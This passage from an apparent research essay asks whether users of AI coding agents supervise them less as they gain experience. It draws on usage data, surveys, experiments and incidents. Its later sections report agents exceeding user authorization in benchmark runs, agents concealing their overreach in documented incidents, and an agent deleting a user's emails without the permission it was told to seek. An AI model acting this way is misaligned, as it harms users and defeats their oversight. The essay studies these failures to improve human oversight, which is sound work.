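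Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message. Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise. Beginners approve each step, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

On a less favorable reading, these users have replaced a check on every action with one that works only while they are watching. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* took roughly this view, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Even at their higher rate, they let 91% of turns run without interruption.

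In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic did not list stopping a dangerous action among the common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented damage. A user can interrupt an agent that has spent five minutes on the wrong approach, but a command that deletes a folder may finish before anyone has read it.

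Interruptions per action could be falling even as interruptions per turn rise. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that the agent took about five actions per message from a novice and about 12 per message from an expert. The study defines expertise as knowledge of the task's subject, not experience with the agent. But if the agent also takes about 12 actions per message from long-time users and about five from new users, long-time users interrupt about 0.75 times per 100 actions, compared with about once for new users.

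It is also unclear how many individuals changed their habits. The comparison covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged at least about five a day. People who used it that heavily may have preferred auto-approve from the beginning. Suppose half of new users auto-approve 40% of their sessions and the other half never do, so the average is 20%. If only the first half stay long enough to reach 750 sessions, the average rises to 40% without anyone becoming less careful. Nothing suggests that the real split was this extreme, but the curve doesn't show how much of the rise comes from people leaving.

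Anthropic's internal figures suggest that some users had good reason to intervene less. Between August and December 2025, interventions by its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

### Nearly every prompt gets approved

In August, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. The company took the contrast as a sign that many people click through prompts by reflex. It had an interest in that conclusion because it was announcing a change that would remove most of those prompts.

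The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, since even a careful reader would approve nearly every prompt. The rejected plans show that users are willing to push back. But a safe plan may still not be what the user wanted, and rejecting it is the usual way to get a better one, whereas users have no similar reason to reject a command that lists files.

Users' settings are better evidence, because users have to change them deliberately. As of June 2026, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Only 5% allowed every command outright, but another 43% had a rule that was nearly as permissive, such as one approving any Python program, which could also delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks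 switched off.

Someone who underweights rare failures might well make these choices, but so might someone who doesn't realize how much a Python rule allows. The rules also stay in place until the user removes them, so a single impatient decision can affect months of work. A growing share of users with such rules doesn't necessarily mean people are becoming more careless.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them (28%), users had turned on automatic approval, and the paper argues that people accept this risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. The 28% is close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start without checks. This comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of users and agents, but it gives no sign that sessions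 without prompts cause more than their share of accidents.

Anthropic also tested directly whether people notice a dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid testers for coding work in an artificial environment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

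The overall rate is probably a poor guide to what developers do on their own machines. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and they had no files or customers of their own to lose. A tester could have read and understood the command, then approved it because nothing in the environment was real. The 13.6% doesn't measure the share of dangerous commands that a reader would notice, because it doesn't distinguish people who read the command and approved it anyway from people who never read it.

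The fall from 17% to 5% may not show that attention fades, because the two rates come from different people. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and Anthropic does not say that it chose the command's position at random. If testers worked for a fixed time, the careful readers would have got through fewer prompts, and those who reached the 50th would mostly have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

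Even if the position was random, the cause would be uncertain. By the 50th prompt, a tester has worked for longer, seen the same kind of box repeatedly, and met only harmless commands, so tiredness, habituation and growing confidence could each explain a decline. A decline within one working session is also weak evidence of how months of safe use affect people, especially since their attention to warnings partly recovers after a break.

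### Code reviewers approve more over time

Following the same people over time is a better way to detect a change in behavior. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied reviews of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone checks before they are added to a project. They took 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI agents, and compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. The data cover 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025, all from fairly popular open-source projects.

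Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the first half to 36.8% in the second. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest didn't change. People leaving the sample can't explain the increase, because every reviewer appears in both halves.

The paper also reports a larger rise, from 27.9% in the first tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. The tenths probably divide each person's own sequence of reviews, since the first five tenths average 29.3% and the last five 36.7%, almost exactly the rates for the earlier and later halves. If so, drop-out would not have inflated the rise. It could have if the last tenth contained only high-numbered reviews, such as a person's 80th or 100th, because only the busiest reviewers got that far, and just 52 of the 400 did 50 or more.

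If approval climbs steadily, the gap between the first and last tenths should be 1.8 times the gap between the two halves, or about 12 points. So the 14.5-point rise is mostly the same trend measured over a longer stretch. But the paper's description of its method is ambiguous, so the paired rise of 6.7 points between the halves is the safer figure.

Reviewers also commented less, with the average falling from 1.01 comments per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last. Those whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues consider this a sign of habituation, arguing that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect the code just as closely.

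That argument is weak. People with good grounds for trust can sensibly inspect less, and work that a reviewer approves needs fewer comments. If approvals never came with comments, the 72% of reviews in the first tenth that withheld approval would have averaged 1.4 comments. By the last tenth, only 58% of reviews withheld approval, so the overall average would fall to about 0.81 even if reviewers commented on those as much as before. Some approvals surely come with comments, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but much of the decline in comments could still follow from the rise in approvals.

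Reviewers don't seem to have become more lenient in general. In the same projects, approvals of human-written pull requests fell from 38% in January to 29% in June, while approvals of agents' work rose. However, the data don't compare each reviewer's early decisions with their later ones, and the human-written changes may have become harder to judge if agents were taking over the routine ones.

Approval may also have risen because the agents' code got better. All four of the main agents in the data received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. The typical size of a pull request didn't shrink, which counts against the idea that agents were getting easier work but doesn't show how good the work was. Approval rose more consistently with the number of reviews a person had done than with the date, but the two increase together for any one reviewer and are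 hard to separate in someone with only ten or twenty reviews.

Reviewers may also have been overloaded. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Pull requests probably spent more of that time waiting in a queue than being read carefully.

In any case, these reviewers had not built up an unbroken run of approvals. Even in the last tenth, they withheld approval from more than half of what they saw. The study is good evidence that people come to approve more of an agent's work, but weak evidence about how they treat very rare failures.

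### What developers say they do

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about how closely they reviewed their agents' code and actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among less careful code reviewers, the figure was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

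The 61% figure may overstate how careless developers are. The survey asked about seven types of action, and a developer who let an agent use the internet freely but read every other request would count toward it. For individual types, the share of developers who often approved requests without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

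The contrast between the two kinds of checking fits the hypothesis. Code reviewers find bugs regularly, so they keep seeing that the effort is useful, while people who read approval prompts may go a year without finding anything worth refusing. If people learn from what they have seen, we would expect them to keep reviewing code carefully but become less careful with prompts. But habituation would produce the same contrast, because prompts look much more alike than pieces of code do and arrive more often.

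Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were less careful on average. Of the 147 who knew of one, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who knew of none. After Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, the odds of often approving actions this way were still about 2.8 times as high for developers who knew of a problem, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 5.8.

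This result suggests that many developers know about the risks and still skip the check. It doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless. Developers who give agents more freedom have more chances to come across problems, and people who readily admit to one thing in a survey may also readily admit to another. The question also covered bad practices, such as passwords written into code, as well as serious incidents.

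The 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved six of the seven action types without close review more often than the other developers. If people matched their checking to the stakes, this group would have checked the most. They may have better protections elsewhere, such as separate test systems, but the survey showed no sign that people who gave their agents more freedom made up for it with more safeguards.

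In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 34% of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful about requests over time. The researchers think this is probably an underestimate. Some of the 18 people they interviewed blamed the number of prompts, and one complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something." Others had grown to trust a particular agent, or paid less attention because the agent was working inside a sandbox, which may be reasonable.

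Most of those surveyed (77%) said they look more closely at an agent's requests to write or delete something or gain extra privileges. If they do, they have become less careful mostly about requests that can't do much harm. But a developer has to read at least part of a command to notice that it deletes something, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands. Either the testers cared less because nothing was at stake, or people are less selective than they think.

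*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) includes interviews with 12 regular users of AI, as well as the experiment mentioned earlier, in which 36 programmers felt confident while missing silent defects. One interviewee described the hypothesis almost exactly: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others checked less when they were in a hurry or when the task didn't matter. One said they knew they were skipping the check and blamed a lack of discipline.

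In the experiment, each programmer completed six tasks with a coding agent, two of which contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. People who often delegated work to AI agents were no better or worse at finding these defects than people who rarely did. Skill in Python mattered more. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects, and advanced programmers resolved 57%. A group of 36 is too small to rule out a modest effect of experience with agents, but the result doesn't support the idea that heavy users have stopped checking for defects.

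The programmers also did not become less careful as the session went on. They resolved 28% of the hidden defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after the researchers had shown them how their earlier solutions turned out. People who use agents outside a study rarely get such prompt and complete feedback.

A smaller comparison points the other way. When a hidden defect came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, participants resolved 12 out of 24. When one trouble-free task came in between, they resolved 1 out of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues still found the difference after adjusting for task difficulty, but the 11 cases came from only six people. If a larger study confirms it, a single success may be enough to make people relax, even though one success is far too little evidence to justify it.

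### Experiments with frequent mistakes

In experiments, unlike in usage records, researchers can set how reliable an AI system is and watch people learn. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI system that was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the system answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the system was to be right next time.

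Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have, given each person's starting beliefs. People also handed over more decisions when they thought the system was more accurate. If users of AI agents learn in the same way, their trust would probably grow more slowly than a clean record warrants. This counts against the hypothesis but doesn't refute it, because people may believe that a rare loss is fairly likely and still choose as if it weren't.

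Another result supports the hypothesis better. People whose estimate of the system's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next, unrelated task with an estimate about 3 points higher. A developer whose agent has edited ordinary files safely for months may carry some trust over to its first job on a live database, though its record with files is weak evidence that it will handle the database safely.

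In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people spent 50 rounds judging whether an AI system was right, using only its stated confidence. When confidence was a fair guide, their accuracy rose from 62% in the first ten rounds to 86% in the last ten. When high confidence meant the system was probably wrong, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues gave 577 people a system that made mistakes in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. Those who saw more errors used it less.

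Participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank records to help plan a trip budget. Salerno and colleagues report that a human explicitly approved most of these seven kinds of overreach. Overreach was common in this study, so people can approve it for reasons other than underweighting rare events. They may have welcomed the extra help.

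The AI system's high error rate is a problem in all these experiments. The table shows how many errors each rate would produce over 750 sessions.

| Experiment or example | Share of cases with an error | Errors in 750 sessions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues | 10% to 70% | 75 to 525 |
| Li and Steyvers | 50% | 375 |
| Anthis and colleagues | 10% to 50% | 75 to 375 |
| Scripted day with 18 actions | 39% | 292 |
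| Dissanayake and colleagues | 67% | 500 |
| Agent that fails once in 2,000 sessions | 0.05% | 0.4 |

People can learn a lot from 50 rounds when half of them go wrong. With the agent in the last row, only about one user in 40 would see any serious failure in 50 sessions, and the rest would have no such failure to learn from.

Field evidence is closer to ordinary use but harder to interpret. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time even though they recognized its flaws. Their trust also depended on the system's transparency and consistency, so a run of good results only partly explains it.

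### Why does checking fall?

The evidence makes it likely that people check agents less as they gain experience, at least when checking means approving individual actions. It is much less clear that they check too little, because none of these data sets includes all three of the failure rate, the share of failures a check would catch, and the size of the loss.

Changes in who uses the agents, and for what, probably account for some of the rise in auto-approve. Anthropic reports that between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent running and deploying software rose from 14% to 21%. But a change in users can't explain why the same 400 code reviewers became more approving.

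The agents may have improved, so justified trust could explain both that result and why Anthropic's staff intervened less. But better performance on ordinary tasks is weak evidence about rare disasters. A developer who correctly sees that an agent writes better code than it did six months ago may wrongly conclude that it is now safe to leave alone with a production server. If deploying software is riskier than fixing bugs, the shift in what people use Claude Code for has made that mistake more dangerous.

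Some people may estimate the risk correctly and accept it. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), based on close observation of people who use conversational AI, found that they weighed what it enabled them to do against the consequences of a mistake, and weren't really deciding whether to trust it. A developer who turns off approval prompts to save two hours a day may be making the same kind of trade-off, which could be a good one if the backups work.

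Fatigue and habituation are the most natural explanations for why users approve prompts without reading them. They fit the complaints about constant clicking, and they would explain a decline within a single session, if that decline is real. Underweighting rare failures fits better with decisions to switch the prompts off, though fatigue could explain those too.

The slow rise in auto-approve is also a slight problem for the small-sample explanation. Someone who decides from five or ten remembered runs should relax within a few dozen sessions and change little after that. But the rise continues to 750 sessions, which suggests a slower cause, such as growing trust or the departure of cautious users. People who judge by similar past cases might also relax gradually, as they build up harmless precedents for one kind of task after another.

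The closest thing to a direct test is *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which collected 365 ratings of ways that agents can fail. People rated a failure as less severe, and were more willing to delegate in future, if they had experienced it than if they only thought it could happen. The paper compares this to the description–experience gap.

This only partly resembles the classic experiments, in which people underweight a rare loss largely because they have seldom or never seen it. These people had experienced the failure and thought it less serious. There are also simpler explanations for this. Mild versions of any failure are probably more common than severe ones, so most people who have experienced a failure will have had a mild case. People who are happy to delegate also use agents more, so they run into more failures.

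No published experiment appears to have varied people's safe experience with an agent separately from the number of prompts they answered. One could give two groups the same 200 harmless runs, asking one group for approval in every run and the other in every tenth run. A third group would do only 20 runs, with a prompt in each. Everyone would then see the same dangerous command. If habituation is the cause of carelessness, the first group should miss the command more often than the second. If underweighting is the cause, the first two groups should miss it about equally often, and more often than the third. Participants would need something real to lose, or they might behave like the paid testers.

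Company records could help answer this sooner. In a pilot program this year, Anthropic let three outside research groups design studies of about 250,000 conversations with Claude, though the researchers saw only aggregated results. In a similar project, researchers could follow the same accounts over time and check whether people turn off approval prompts after a long run without trouble or after a day with unusually many interruptions.

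Until someone does this, fatigue and habituation are better explanations for why people approve prompts without reading them. Underweighting rare failures may well be part of why people turn the prompts off, but the evidence so far would look much the same if it weren't.

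## What do people do after a failure, a near miss or news of someone else's loss?

People who watch a computer program make mistakes often refuse to rely on it afterwards, even when its mistakes are smaller than their own. If users of AI agents react this way, many of those who have seen an agent fail could become too cautious instead of underweighting failures.

### Giving up on a program that makes mistakes

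*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on this reaction. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and forecast how well MBA students would do. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. Some participants saw 15 of the model's forecasts along with the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

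Among people who saw both sets of forecasts, the model was wrong by an average of 23 percentile points and the participants by 27. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. The same thing happened in three further experiments, including two in which the model's errors were about half as large as the participants'. Across all five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the model do better, and they were still among the least likely to bet on it.

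Participants seemed to forgive their own errors more easily than the model's. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 among those who had seen no forecasts and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own results, a difference that could be due to chance.

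Participants came to distrust the model because they watched it make errors. Those who hadn't seen any results were more confident in it than in themselves. This fits with *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), which found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's.

This is good evidence against any general claim that experience makes people trust machines too much, but it has little bearing on rare failures. The model was wrong by some margin on nearly every forecast, whereas underweighting concerns events that people seldom or never see. A developer could lose patience with an agent that keeps misreading instructions and still disregard the chance that it will delete a database. The experiments also compared people who had seen the model's errors with people who had seen nothing, so nobody went through hundreds of good results before a bad one.

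Participants also had to use the model for all ten of the forecasts that counted or for none, whereas a developer can correct an agent's work and carry on. According to a follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Being able to correct the work probably makes developers more tolerant of bad code than these participants were of bad forecasts, but it wouldn't help with a deletion they can't undo.

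The studies of newer AI systems described earlier have conflicting results on how people respond to errors. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people used the system less when it made more mistakes, but in *Babysitting AI Agents*, people who had experienced a failure were more willing to delegate. It is also unclear how long any extra caution lasts. Among the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues, it seemed to fade after one trouble-free task, whereas in the button experiments it peaked well after a loss (the wavy recency effect). Participants in these studies had little of their own to lose, so the results are weak evidence of how a developer behaves after losing a month's work.

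### Who is still using the agent?

People who avoid an option after one bad result never learn whether that result was unusual. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will never sit on a cold one either.

Suppose an agent saves an hour on 80% of tasks and wastes two hours on the other 20%. It is worth using, because it saves 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 hours per task on average. Suppose also that each developer gives up as soon as the agent has wasted more of their time than it has saved. One in five will give up after the first task. Another 16% will save an hour on the first task, lose two on the second and give up. So 36% of developers abandon a useful agent within two tasks, and because they stop using it, they don't find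 out that they were unlucky.

People who overestimate the agent find out because they keep using it. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* describes how learners correct their overestimates of an option but not their underestimates. The paper extends the argument to people who use a disappointing option less without dropping it entirely. An example is a developer who, after an accident, lets the agent write only documentation, which gives little information about how the agent would now handle a database.

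When failures are rare, even overestimates of an agent's safety can last for years. If an agent does serious damage in one session out of 2,000, a developer who thinks it is perfectly safe will need an average of 2,000 sessions to find out otherwise. At 750 sessions a year, that takes more than two and a half years. The developers who quit are wrong because they have stopped learning about the agent, but those who stay may also be wrong because they haven't yet seen it do serious damage.

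When harmed users quit, the agent also looks safer from the experience of those who remain. If 1,000 developers start using this agent, about 687 will get through the first year without serious damage. If the other 313 all quit, none of the remaining users will have had serious damage, although the agent is as dangerous as before. If only half of the 313 quit, 81% of the remaining users will have had no serious damage, compared with 69% of those who started. A newcomer who asks current users whether the agent has ever done them serious damage will therefore get an answer that is too reassuring.

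Some of the people who keep using the agent face less risk because they use it for safer work. The table shows an invented case in which half the developers let the agent change live databases, and everyone who suffers serious damage stops using it.

| Main use of the agent | Serious failures per session | Developers at the start | Still using it after 750 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing live databases | 1 in 500 | 500 | 111 |
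| Editing ordinary files | 1 in 20,000 | 500 | 482 |
| Both groups together | about 1 in 980 at the start | 1,000 | 593 |

The average failure rate among the remaining 593 developers has fallen to about 1 in 2,400, which justifies some extra confidence for the group as a whole, but not for the 111 who work on live databases. Their risk is the same as on their first day, even though their clean records look just like everyone else's.

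The size of this selection effect depends on how many users quit after a serious failure, and there seem to be no published figures on that for AI agents. If most people restore a backup and continue, the effect will be small. The Claude Code users with 750 sessions in Anthropic's study may include few who had a serious failure, either because people who had one quit or because few people ever had one.

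### When a lucky escape feels like a success

A near miss could have caused serious harm but, by luck, did not. For example, an agent might run a delete command in the wrong folder, but the folder happens to hold only old copies.

Near misses should be very useful for learning about rare failures because they are much more common. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong folder in one session out of 200, and nine times out of ten the folder contains nothing of value. Serious damage then occurs in one session out of 2,000, as before. In 750 sessions, a developer has only a 31% chance of suffering serious damage but a 97% chance of at least one near miss. The average is between three and four. A developer who noticed four such deletions, and knew that luck prevents the damage in nine cases out of ten, would estimate the rate of serious damage as

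(4/750) × (1/10) ≈ 1 in 1,900,

which is very close to the truth. A developer who files the same four events under "no harm done" has learned nothing from 750 sessions except that the agent is safe.

Experiments suggest that people often make the second developer's mistake. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) found that people judged near misses as successes and then made riskier choices. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011), members of the public and professional risk experts decided how much flood insurance to buy. Those who had experienced a near miss chose less insurance than the others, and some chose none, according to a summary on Newswise. In a second study, people who had escaped an earlier disaster by chance were less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.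 The experts showed the same pattern, so a developer's technical knowledge may not prevent it.

A near miss can also lead people to take more risk. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found this effect when people interpreted the event as a disaster that did not occur. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls this a "resilient" near miss. When people see a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, which Dillon calls "vulnerable", they are more likely to protect themselves. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), people who learned about an earlier near miss without any damage were less likely to prepare for a hurricane than people who had learned nothing or people whose near miss came with obvious signs of harm.

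Dillon's explanation fits the distinction between underweighting and underestimation. A near miss seems to make the event feel less dangerous, mainly by making its consequences seem milder, without changing how likely people think it is. A developer whose agent has twice deleted an unimportant folder might still say that wrong deletions are fairly common but stop thinking of them as disasters.

These experiments relied largely on hypothetical storms, and the results from real ones are more mixed. Dillon describes a study by Dow and Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996, Bertha and Fran. Bertha missed South Carolina after residents had evacuated, but this false alarm played only a minor part in their decisions about whether to leave again for Fran. The study is an imperfect test of the near-miss effect because the residents had taken precautions the first time, but it does show that a harmless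 outcome doesn't always make people careless.

Some harmless outcomes should make a developer less worried. A sandbox that blocks a dangerous deletion will probably block the same command next time. But if the deletion went ahead and hit a worthless folder, only luck protected the developer. Both events leave the project intact, so a busy developer has little reason to find out which one happened.

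### How a warning sign becomes normal

Groups can reinterpret near misses too. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA and its contractor decided to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas had escaped. Engineers had found damaged rings after several earlier flights, although the design did not allow for such damage. Each time, they analyzed the problem, concluded that the remaining safety margin was enough, and approved further flights. When those flights returned safely, everyone came to expect the damage.

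Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*. In her account, the engineers followed their procedures and managers did not knowingly break the rules, but the standard for acceptable damage shifted gradually, and no single step looked reckless to the people who took it. The day before the launch, some engineers argued against flying in unusually cold weather, but they had trouble making their case against a record of successful flights.

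The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in a December 2025 blog post. He argued that companies were treating the unreliable output of AI models as dependable, and mistaking the absence of a successful attack for good security. For example, a team of developers might switch off approval prompts to meet a deadline, then leave them off because nothing went wrong. A new colleague might then copy the settings without considering whether they are safe.

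That colleague hasn't learned from experience at all, which is a problem for the claim that users judge agents mainly by their own runs. A group's habits can reduce checking even if each member would weigh rare failures correctly. Vaughan's engineers also differ from most people in the button experiments. They saw the warning sign repeatedly and had an explanation for it, so they misread a fairly common event more than they overlooked a rare one.

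The Challenger analogy is limited as evidence because writers choose Challenger for its disastrous outcome. Organizations relax many rules without an accident following, sometimes because the rules were too strict. A team that stops reading prompts for harmless commands may be drifting towards an accident, or it may only have dropped an unnecessary check.

### Oversteps that leave no trace

People can learn from a near miss only if they notice it, and many of an agent's mistakes are hard to notice. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents exceed what the user has authorized. It starts with a made-up example in which a user asks an agent to suggest emails to archive or delete. The agent supplies the list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few promotions. No important email is lost, so a user who checked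 only the list might never find out.

Zhang and colleagues collected 44 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, turned them into test tasks, and varied these to get 286 tasks. They defined in advance what counted as finishing each task and which actions went beyond it. The test environment didn't block the forbidden actions, but the agent could always finish without them. A simulated user could answer questions. The researchers ran every task with four AI models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs.

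Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and framework, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall. Agents overstepped less often when they had consulted the user before finishing (14.0%) than when they had not (21.6%), though they consulted the user in only about a third of runs. In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures in the task led to more overstepping (23.5%) than malicious instructions planted in it (17.6%).

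The researchers built the tasks from situations in which agents had already gone too far, so a developer should not expect a 19.2% rate at work. The data are more useful for judging how many of these oversteps a user would notice. Agents finished the assigned job in 1,209 (about 92%) of the runs in which they overstepped, so a user who checked only whether the work was done would have seen all of those runs as successes. And 37% of the oversteps came in tasks where the forbidden action did no direct harm to safety or privacy, so there would have been no damage to discover later.

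If the rate in ordinary use were a tenth of the rate in the test, a developer would have about 14 oversteps in 750 sessions. If they noticed only those where the agent also failed to finish the job, they would notice about one. Their record would look nearly clean because they hadn't seen most of the warning signs, regardless of how much weight they gave to what they did see.

Showing people each action doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, every participant saw a plain-language description of each action, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved. Participants still approved most kinds of overreach. If they saw the extra actions as helpful, they were unlikely to remember them as near misses.

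Agents also sometimes hide what they have done. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, and 25 of them involved both overreach and deception. METR counts steps to avoid detection as deception. Somebody eventually discovered all of these cases, so the list can't show how often concealment succeeds.

### Summer Yue's inbox

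In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to ask before acting. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent deleted hundreds of emails without asking. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

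Yue had first tried the agent on a small test inbox. When someone asked whether she had made a beginner's mistake, she agreed and explained, "Got overconfident because this workflow had been working on my toy inbox for weeks" (IBTimes UK, *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*).

Yue's real inbox was much larger, and Fortune (2026) reported that it was too large for the instruction that had worked in the trial. When an agent's working record gets too long, the software condenses it into a summary, which engineers call compaction. Yue said that compaction removed her instruction to ask first. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records the same cause but uses the more cautious wording that the agent "attempted to delete" her emails.

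This incident fits the hypothesis about as closely as a single case can. After weeks of good results, the user gave the agent wider access, and she attributed the mistake to overconfidence. She worked in AI safety, so she must have known that agents sometimes ignore instructions.

But her mistake may have had little to do with how she weighed a rare event. The test inbox was apparently too small to trigger the fault. If so, the weeks of testing included no relevant trials, and remembering every run perfectly would not have helped. She generalized from the test inbox to one that differed in a way she hadn't considered. Even without that difference, her evidence was weak. If "weeks" meant 30 daily runs without a failure, the rule of three would exclude only failure rates above about 10%.

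Yue also took more precautions than many users would, testing the agent on data she didn't mind losing and requiring it to ask for permission. She gave her explanation after the event, when it is easy to blame overconfidence, and nobody has counted the people who moved an agent from a test inbox to a real one without trouble. The incident shows that an agent's clean record can persuade a well-informed person to extend its access too soon, but not how often that happens or whether reading about a similar accident beforehand would have stopped Yue.

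### Users, former users and people who only read the news

Yue's story reached far more people than had ever used OpenClaw. If the laboratory pattern holds, people who know agents only from such stories are likely to overweight the risk of disaster, while regular users underweight it.

The experiments support the first half of that prediction less directly than it might seem, because the people who overweighted rare events in them had read exact probabilities. News reports describe a disaster in detail but leave out the probability. For example, the accountancy body ICAEW published *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), a collection of incidents presented as warnings to companies. A reader of such a collection learns what can go wrong, but not how many uneventful runs there were for each accident. The reader could therefore easily overestimate the odds, whether or not they also give those odds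 too much weight when deciding.

In *Imagining Worse than Reality*, Reinhardt compared people who had evacuated from a real hurricane with survey respondents who considered a hypothetical one, and found stronger reactions to the hypothetical hurricane. The severity ratings in *Babysitting AI Agents* showed much the same pattern. But the experienced group in both studies had been through the bad event, whereas most users of agents have not been through a catastrophic failure. The findings are therefore better evidence of how people recover from trouble than of how they regard a danger they have never experienced.

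Wu and colleagues surveyed developers and found that those who knew about incidents were no more cautious than those who didn't. This would fit the idea that users discount other people's losses, but the survey had no comparison group of people who don't use agents.

A simple comparison of users and non-users would be biased because people who fear agents are less likely to start using them. Researchers would need to measure both groups' concern before and after they read about the same loss. They would also need to separate people who have never used an agent from those who gave one up. Most surveys would count a developer who quit after losing a database as a non-user, even though that developer's fear comes from experience rather than the news.

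## Do warnings, statistics and rehearsed failures restore caution?

A company that wants people to check its agent more carefully can warn them about serious failures, tell them how often these happen, or let them practice on failures that do no damage. Psychologists have tested all three, but mostly on people clicking buttons, choosing investments or running simulated machinery. Few of the tests involved AI agents, so most lessons for agents are extrapolations.

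### Warnings that come after safe use

Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings’ impact*, had people choose between two buttons 100 times. One always paid 10 cents. The other usually paid 13 cents but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $15. Half the participants read a warning about the $15 loss before their first click. The rest read it after 50 clicks, with a note that the warning had been true from the beginning.

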